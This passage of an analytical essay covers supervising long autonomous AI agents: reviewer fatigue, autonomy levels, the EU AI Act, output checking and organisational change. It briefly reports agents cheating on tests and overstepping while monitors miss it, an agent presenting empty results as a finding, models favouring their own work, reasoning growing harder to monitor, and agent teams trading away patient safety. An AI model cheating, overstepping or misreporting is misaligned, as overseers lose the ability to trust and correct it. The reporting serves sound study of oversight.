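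A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people. Some tasks were also much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A good agent succeeds hundreds of times, and if this result holds up, one success may be enough to make people relax.

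Clearer displays haven't solved the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order, and one participant believed it although the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

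Asking more questions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system referred every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones went through. When it referred only the riskiest 64% of actions, the share fell to 42%. The result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and nobody has measured how quickly real reviewers of AI agents tire. But it illustrates how a request about a harmless action uses up attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous one.

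Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate supervisors and preserve their skills. These proposals are sensible, but most of the evidence for them comes from older kinds of automation. For the payroll port, an easier remedy is to ask the engineer seven good questions instead of 900 poor ones.

### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. The last column applies the levels to the payroll port:

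| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The engineer ports the program and asks for help with single functions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The engineer ports the tax rules while the agent ports the rest |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise | The agent asks how payslips should look |
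| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions | The agent asks for a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The engineer reads the log in the morning |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that other scales grade an agent by its performance or its own role. The idea goes back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's version to decide how strictly a company should control its agents. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

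One level can't describe a run of several days. The engineer may be a consultant at six, when the agent presents its plan, and an approver until bedtime. Overnight, the agent has to wait if it needs approval, and if it continues without approval, the engineer becomes an observer. Different actions can also need different levels at the same time, as when the agent is free to name its variables but needs permission to touch the live salary database. For long runs, the levels are more useful for classifying individual decisions than for classifying the whole agent.

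The scale also gives little information about the number of agents. Osmani separates how far one agent may go alone from how many agents a person coordinates, because these require different skills. A person may do well at approving one agent's requests, but with 40 agents they have the same role on Feng's scale and a fortieth of the time for each. Feng and colleagues leave open the related question of how an approver can avoid meaningless rubber-stamping.

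### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, people must by law be able to effectively oversee any AI system classed as high-risk while it is in use. Under the law's text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

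The duty doesn't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The payroll port would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that spends three days ranking job applicants probably would.

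Article 14 of the EU AI Act suits long runs better than a rule that a person must approve every action. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a daily check could in principle be enough if the agent's actions are strictly limited between checks. Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't prescribe particular forms of approval, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that position, but the research on fatigue supports it for runs with hundreds of steps.

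Article 14's weak point is the word "effectively", because being aware of automation bias doesn't seem to be enough to overcome it. Dissanayake's participants knew that the checks were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden defects. A supervisor with training, a log and a stop button might still catch fewer than half of the mistakes. To find out whether oversight works, a company would have to plant some mistakes and count how many the supervisor finds, much as the engineer did with the faults in the test suite. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test.

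Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This is easy for a program that scores one application at a time, but an agent on its third day may be halfway through moving a database, with ten subagents still at work. To stop it safely, the harness must be able to finish or reverse the current step, stop the subagents and record what remains. Somebody also has to know when to press the button. If nobody is watching, the harness needs to raise an alarm or pause the run until a person has looked.

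## Checking what the agent has produced

Even when the engineer sets the goal well and answers the agent's questions, someone has to decide whether to use the result. The OpenAI agent that built a design tool in about 25 hours wrote roughly 30,000 lines of code. A careful reader who gets through 300 lines an hour would need 100 hours to read it all. Ten such agents would produce 1,000 hours of reading in the same 25 hours.

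Agents are also getting faster. Claude needed eleven days for the Fermat proof in August. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model had formalised the theorem in 30 hours, about nine times as fast. Mathematicians' reading speed has not increased to match, so review becomes the scarce resource wherever a person has to do it. How much a person has to do depends on the number of items to check and the kind of work.

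### What a random sample can find

The obvious way to save time is to check a random sample. If a share d of a very large number of items is defective, the chance that n random checks include at least one defective item is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With 1% of items defective, 50 checks find a defect only about 39% of the time, and 300 checks about 95%:

| Share defective | 50 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
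|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |

If a fraction d of the items are defective, a reviewer has to check about 3/d randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of finding a defect. So if 300 randomly chosen payslips are all correct, the engineer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the rest are wrong.

The 95% chance of finding a defect in 300 checks assumes that the checker recognises every defect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. A checker who did no better would have a 69% chance, so a clean sample would be weaker evidence that the work is sound.

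Sampling is a good way to estimate how common a fault is, but a poor way to catch rare, serious ones. Suppose the new payroll program pays one employee in 10,000 a hundred times the right salary. A sample of 300 payslips has a 3% chance of including that employee. If it doesn't, the engineer may correctly conclude that nearly all the payslips are right, and the company will still lose the money.

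For faults like this, a quick check of every item is better than a careful check of a few. The harness could compare each payslip with the previous month's and list any that changed by more than 30%. That would catch the absurd salary, but only because somebody had anticipated this kind of fault. The engineer could also read every line of code that sends money or deletes records, which would take two hours for 600 lines, and sample the rest.

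### Which work is easiest to check

Checking is easy when a machine can do most of it, and when a mistake shows up soon after the agent makes it. By that standard, the main kinds of work rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest:

| Kind of work | What a computer can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | Whether it proves the right statement, and what the idea is |
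| Code with tests | Behaviour in the cases tested | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Code that a maintainer must live with | The tests and some rules of style | Whether the design fits the project and people can change it later |
| Analysis | The calculations | Whether the data and method answer the question |
| Strategy | Very little at the time | Nearly everything, until the results arrive |

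A proof can be far harder to produce than a business plan and still be far easier to check, so the ranking doesn't follow difficulty. The same kind of work can also rank higher or lower depending on whether there is something to check it against. The payroll port can be compared with the old program, but a new payroll program for a country with different taxes would have no such reference.

An analysis is hard to check because its method can be wrong even when every calculation is correct. When GPT-6 Astra presented empty answers from its own experiment as a finding, rerunning its calculations would have produced the same finding. To catch the error, somebody had to ask why the answers were empty. Strategic advice may still be hard to judge after the outcome is known. If a company follows an agent's advice to open a branch in Leeds and the branch fails two years later, nobody knows whether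 a branch in York would have done better. A manager who checks the advice beforehand has to think through much of the problem again, which takes up most of the time the agent saved.

Work like this also takes more effort to grade than most benchmarks, as Hong and colleagues note about Epoch AI's tasks, so there is less evidence about how well agents do it.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

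Because Lean checks the Fermat proof, people don't have to read its 29,511 theorems, but they still have to check that the final statement and its definitions mean what they appear to mean.

For example, natural numbers in Lean start at zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Suppose the engineer wants a proof that the payroll program prints a warning whenever pay minus deductions is below zero, and the agent represents both amounts as natural numbers. The difference can then never be below zero, so the theorem is true of every program, including one that never prints a warning. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't show that the program prints the warning when it should.

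One way to catch this is to break the program on purpose by deleting the warning, then ask the agent to prove the theorem again. If the agent still succeeds, the theorem's statement is wrong. Programmers check test suites the same way, by planting faults in the code.

Formal proof saves the most reading when the claim is much shorter than the argument for it. Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example because its statement takes one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. A complete specification of a payroll program would have to include the tax rules, and checking that specification might take as long as checking the code.

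People may also fail to understand a proof they have every reason to trust. They already knew the argument for Fermat's Last Theorem, but when an agent finds a new proof, somebody still has to work out its central idea before other mathematicians can apply that idea elsewhere. Lean doesn't help much with this.

### When passing the tests isn't enough

Software projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and have to work with the code afterwards. In a study published in March 2026, METR had four active maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 changes written by agents. All but 31 of these had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which changes came from agents.

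The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the scores from the tests alone.

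Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the original problem. These failures are more worrying because the tests should have caught them. Newer Claude models wrote better code than older ones, and GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Claude models.

METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may well do better. But the human solutions to these tasks changed only about 17 lines on average, and an overnight run produces far more code for a maintainer to object to. The maintainers also ignored missing tests that they would normally have asked for.

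The 68% figure means that maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human changes that their projects had once accepted, so a single reviewer's verdict is a noisy measurement. They rated about 85% of those changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

Tests can also be too strict. METR checked 27 problems for this and found only one where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. But OpenAI explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that is just as good. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Strict tests can't explain METR's main result, though, because the maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests.

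Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would stop a maintainer from accepting it. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total across all the criteria, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that a maintainer would accept 45% of the changes.

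These are some of the scores Cognition published at the launch, with each model at its best setting:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost on the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

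In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. The harder version separates the models more clearly. Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by 28 points on it, compared with 10 on the old version.

Cognition attributes much of the difficulty to unwritten requirements. It contrasts FrontierCode with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions list what to build, what to leave out and how the hidden test will measure speed. Models are now very good at following such instructions. FrontierCode's tasks require an agent to infer more. If the instructions mention a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both. In the payroll program, an agent told that monthly overtime is wrong should also check weekly overtime, even though a test of the monthly module would pass whether or not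 it did.

### Models as reviewers

A second model can read everything without tiring, and sometimes finds what people have missed. While Cognition was checking its tasks, an agent found a security flaw in code that a project had already accepted. People confirmed it and reported it to the maintainers. Human and automated review together found so many overlooked cases that in 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project adopted.

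On realistic programming tasks, the AI monitors in ImpossibleBench missed 35% to 58% of cheating. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of cases where Claude had overstepped. Both were looking for misconduct, so these rates may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

Even a mediocre model reviewer is useful for deciding which changes a person should read. If ten of 1,000 changes are defective, and the model flags 60% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags about 56 changes. A person who reads those 56 has a chance to catch six defects, though the other four go through without anyone reading them. A random sample of the same size would contain about half a defect on average.

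Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each catch 60% of defects independently, all three miss only 0.4³, or about 6%. Suppose instead that a quarter of the defects are of a kind that none of them can see, and that each independently catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they miss just under 26%, and adding reviewers who can't see that kind of defect either would never bring the figure below 25%.

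Shared blind spots are most likely when the reviewer is another copy of the model that did the work. If "round half-cents up" is ambiguous for negative amounts, both copies may read it the same way and agree that the code is correct. In Anthropic's shop, the supervising agent had the same weaknesses as the agent it supervised. A model from another developer may make different mistakes, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so the mistakes may still overlap. It also makes sense to give the reviewer the original specification and the running program without the worker's account, since a persuasive explanation can mislead a model as well as a person.

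A model may also favour its own work. In Epoch AI's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A harness that uses a model to choose between versions could therefore replace an engineer's good module with the model's worse one and record the change as an improvement. Hiding the author's name may not prevent this if the model is responding to a familiar style.

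Some AI reviewers also read the reasoning that an agent writes out. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. A reviewer of the payroll port should therefore rely mainly on the files and on tests it has run itself.

### How a conference changed its rules

Theoretical computer scientists ran short of time to review papers in 2026. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, said AI tools had made it much easier to produce papers that make progress on important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem. Such authors can't say why their result matters or what to try next, though the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another's talks.

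STOC, a theory conference, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, and the public list has 1,665. Even if only one of the 99 committee members reads each paper, that is about 17 papers per member. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% in a year, and those to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tripled to 60,000.

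STOC adopted five rules for 2027, which it calls experiments:

- An author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors give their names, where earlier committees had judged papers anonymously, because people should stand behind their work.
- Submissions are public, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI tools without breaking confidentiality.
- An author must present the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
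- Authors and reviewers may all use AI if they disclose it, but reviewers must still judge the work themselves.

STOC's video rule moves some of the work of review to the authors. An AI model can help write a fifth paper as easily as the first, but a person still has to learn each one well enough to explain it. Under STOC's instructions, the committee will treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching all 1,665 would take between 555 and 833 hours.

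A correct and important proof could therefore lose its place because its author explains it badly. That is defensible for a conference, which can offer only a limited number of talks, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a proof is right. A recorded talk is also weaker evidence of understanding than answers to live questions, since authors may use AI to organise the presentation. The limit of five papers can't control the total if many more people submit, which may be part of what happened.

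FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, has also changed its rules on AI. For 2026, it banned AI-generated text in papers, apart from disclosed help with formatting, grammar and fluency. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. FAccT is also setting clearer limits on AI assistance in reviewing. Neither conference accepts an AI system as an author, so a person must always take responsibility for the paper.

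The engineer could apply the video rule to the payroll port. Before the new program pays anyone, the engineer would explain to a colleague how each module works and where its results differ from the old program's. Any module the engineer can't explain is the one to read first.

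## How long autonomous work would change organisations

If agents did a large share of a company's work in long unattended runs, people's jobs and the speed of projects would change, and perhaps the size of the company too. Economists and technologists have made detailed predictions about these changes. Since mid-2026, several AI companies have published figures on their own use of agents, though most measure activity rather than results.

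### Workers as managers of agents

Many people predict that workers will become managers of agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the unit of work changing from a single exchange with a chatbot to a long task that a person delegates. People also seem to be delegating bigger tasks. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the value of the typical task, judged by what similar freelance jobs pay, rose by about 25% in seven months.

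The number of runs one person can direct depends mostly on how much attention each run needs. Suppose a run like the payroll port takes the engineer 30 minutes to specify, 10 minutes to answer questions and 80 minutes to check. At two hours per run, the engineer can direct four runs in an eight-hour day. Agents that work twice as fast wouldn't change this number, but better tests that cut the checking to 20 minutes would raise it to eight.

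Questions from different agents also get in one another's way. In the simplest model of a queue, where questions arrive at random and some take longer to answer than others, the average wait before the person turns to a question is

wait = answering time × u / (1 − u)

If a manager takes five minutes on average to answer an agent's question, the agent waits five minutes when the manager spends half the day answering questions and 45 minutes when the manager spends 90% of the day on them. A fully occupied manager therefore leaves many agents idle.

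OpenAI reports that more and more of its researchers run four or more agents at once. The count includes subagents that other agents started, so it doesn't show that people can follow four separate jobs.

People may not keep the management jobs either. Agents planned and assigned most of the work in Cursor's browser project. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes companies that have human boards and some human workers but effectively no human managers. The story isn't evidence, but it illustrates a possibility that the prediction leaves out. Agents could take over management before they take over some of the work that managers supervise.

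For now, people choose the direction. Very little of what OpenAI's coding agents produce is high-level planning. But this may be changing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

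### How the remaining human work limits speed

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose they take over a share s of a job and do it k times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. The job then takes (1 − s) + s/k of its former time, so

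speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast agents would only make it five times as fast:

| Share of the work automated | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
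| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once agents are fast, automating more of the job saves more time than speeding them up further. In the example where agents do 80% of the work, the fifth left to humans now accounts for 71% of the time the job takes. OpenAI likewise expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks in its own research, and that computing power may become another.

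The formula leaves out the time people spend checking. If checking takes 10% of the job's original time, the speed-up in the example falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

The formula also describes a single job from start to finish. An engineer who turns to another project while the agents work can complete more jobs in a year than the formula implies. In the example with checking, each job needs 30% of the attention it once did, so the engineer can handle 3.3 times as many jobs, although each one finishes only 2.6 times as fast. A company's total output may therefore increase by a larger factor than the speed of each job.

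### What the companies' figures measure

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, and doesn't establish that research became 3.1 times as productive. A single agent running day and night would log almost as many hours.

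The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, uses more than $600 of computation a day at the prices outside customers pay. At the 90th percentile, the figure is over $7,000. Over 230 working days, that comes to $138,000 at the median and $1.6 million at the 90th percentile. These sums aren't good evidence of the agents' value, because OpenAI doesn't limit its employees' use and researchers therefore don't have to choose between agents and something else.

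The mix of tasks is more informative. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of task, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

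Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by June, according to The Next Web, and over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae. The filing also puts the daily code contributed per engineer at more than 45 times its 2024 level. This doesn't show that engineers made 45 times as much progress, because agents can write long programs where short ones would do, and the figure includes code that is later discarded.

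Anthropic has also tried to measure who leads the work. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company put Claude's share at 26% in September. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude then studied how employees carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

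The share of work that Claude leads was below 1% in February. Part of the rise to 26% may come from the scale, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads". A model is also a questionable judge of its own contribution. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly, the formula would give a speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. The true effect could be larger, since Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work.

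In October 2026, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

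However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The effect may have grown within weeks, or the index may have lagged behind it. A measured index deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, but it can't show what happened after October.

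METR (2026) explains why this question is difficult. Reports of what AI contributed to a project favour successes, and it is hard to assess how much AI contributed compared with people. Faster progress in the models would be better evidence, but researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from that of people and computing power, and they could see the gains only after a new model exists.

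Two large software rewrites come closer to measuring results, because each replaced a working product:

| Project | Size | People | Time | Reported AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, from Zig to Rust | About 535,000 lines of old code | One engineer supervising Claude | 11 days | Not included here |
| The software behind GitHub's Copilot agent | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust | One engineer did most of the directing, with a team in support | About three and a half months | About $120,000 |

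The Bun figures come from Sumner, and the GitHub figures come from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). GitHub's engineer estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If so, it finished three and a half to seven times as fast, and the saving in labour was even larger.

That is a real gain, but it is based on an estimate by someone closely involved, and nobody has rebuilt the same software without agents for comparison. Rewrites also suit agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. The cost of maintaining so much new code will not be clear for years. Just reading GitHub's new code would take one person about 2,700 hours at 300 lines an hour.

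### Would firms become smaller or larger?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using the market costs something. A company that hires an outside payroll service must find one, negotiate a price, write a contract and check that the service keeps to it. If that costs more than managing its own payroll staff, the company does the work itself.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to do much of this searching, bargaining and monitoring very cheaply. An agent can request quotes from hundreds of suppliers and keep negotiating for months, since its time costs little. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the boundary between what firms make and what they buy will shift significantly, though they don't predict that firms will shrink. One likely result is that firms will buy more from outside.

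Agents may also make it cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm. Suppose in-house payroll costs $100,000 plus $15,000 for management, and an outside service charges $95,000 plus $30,000 in transaction costs:

| Situation | Cost in-house | Cost outside | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | $115,000 | $125,000 | In-house |
| Agents cut transaction costs to $10,000 | $115,000 | $105,000 | Outside |
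| Agents also cut management costs to $3,000 | $103,000 | $105,000 | In-house |

The size of firms therefore depends on which cost falls further, and neither argument alone can settle that.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that firms would become much larger if AI systems could do nearly anything a person can. A firm could copy its best engineer a million times, or a whole team that works well together. It could also copy its chief executive into every management position, so that one mind oversees every product and piece of code. The copies would share what they learn with almost no misunderstanding, and none would put its own career before the firm's interests.

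Patel doesn't think one firm would take over the whole economy. A firm's internal plans can stop matching what customers want, and profits and losses correct them. He also sees a new weakness at the top, because shareholders would know as little as they do now about a company whose AI managers know everything. Patel is only 25% sure that his description is roughly right, and it concerns systems far more capable than today's agents.

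*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect concentration. If agents keep improving with more data, and a firm can copy each improvement to all its agents, large firms will have lower costs. *The Headless Firm* (2026), by contrast, uses a model of coordination costs to predict small firms that can serve large markets.

There isn't yet good evidence about firm size either way. Researchers can more readily test the argument that copies coordinate easily, because they can already build teams from copies of one model.

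### What happens in teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. The single agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500.

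No program could meet both goals. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. That would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and saving money, and the researchers measured which the agents chose in about 30 runs for each model and type of team.

Teams of agents generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't infer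 how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else in the group. Each programmer agent worked on its own module, and teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. In the payroll port, one agent could write a correct salary module and another a correct tax module without either checking whether the final payslip made sense.

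Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. This table shows the average effect of some of them on the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team, and how much of that effect the three behaviours (testing, noticing and fixing) statistically explain:

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
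| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Having a lead made it more likely that someone would test and repair the program. The document made agents more cautious in their own modules but did not make them check the whole program. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks.

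For safety, it seems to matter that one agent knows the goal for the whole system and has the authority to act on it. Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. Neither did reviews by other agents, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

The results are limited because all the models came from Anthropic, and in the news task the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The safety score also rewards unlimited caution, since a program that treats every patient misses nobody. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore used the single agent's choice as their standard, which is sensible, but that choice may still be wrong.

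Different problems arise when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios in which several users shared something scarce. It compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The scenarios covered four settings: a computing budget, a code-merging queue, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

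Teams of agents generally did worse than a single agent. When researchers had agents share a computation budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. The share of agents that did anything also fell as teams grew from four agents to 16, from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

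The best remedy depended on what had gone wrong:

- **Computation budget.** Nobody was deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size, and a lead with instructions to rank jobs by value beat the single agent in teams of four and eight.
- **Clinic.** Agents often put urgent patients on a waiting list or booked them too late instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.
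- **Group orders and bookings.** Agents often placed an order before a message about someone's request had entered their context. A lead made almost no difference. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's previously failed attempts, compared with 45.5% when the researchers simply ran them again.

Naming a lead settles who is responsible, but it doesn't help when a message arrives too late. Companies will find it easier to appoint a lead for their own agents than for a group that includes customers' and suppliers' agents.

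Identical agents can work poorly as a group because they tend to make the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had eight jobs to complete. Groups running a model called Sol completed six on average. They completed only 5.1 when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, but 7.25 when each received a different number, which gave the agents a way to make different choices. Different numbers also helped groups running Gemini, but not those running Haiku.

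These experiments cast doubt on Patel's assumption for today's agents. Copies of a model may share a goal and still duplicate one another's work or leave the same job undone. But the systems Patel imagines would exchange much richer information than text messages, so the experiments can't show whether the firms he describes would work.

### Why organisations may change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect all these changes to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and the still slower work of changing habits, firms and laws. Their main example is electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned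 the buildings around production lines and changed how they organised and trained workers.

They also note that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down. If one department always sends its overtime figures late, an agent may not be able to learn that from any file, so each company has to discover such things for itself. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a commercial sepsis tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

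Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the prediction that jobs will change, since they expect a growing share of work to consist of controlling AI. Their view also gives a reason why the automated share in the speed-up formula may grow slowly outside AI companies, and it suggests that firms will keep their present boundaries for a long time, however much agents could change transaction costs.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, which no longer fits the Bun and GitHub rewrites. They also cite another group's August 2024 estimate that generative AI assisted at most 3.5% of American working hours.

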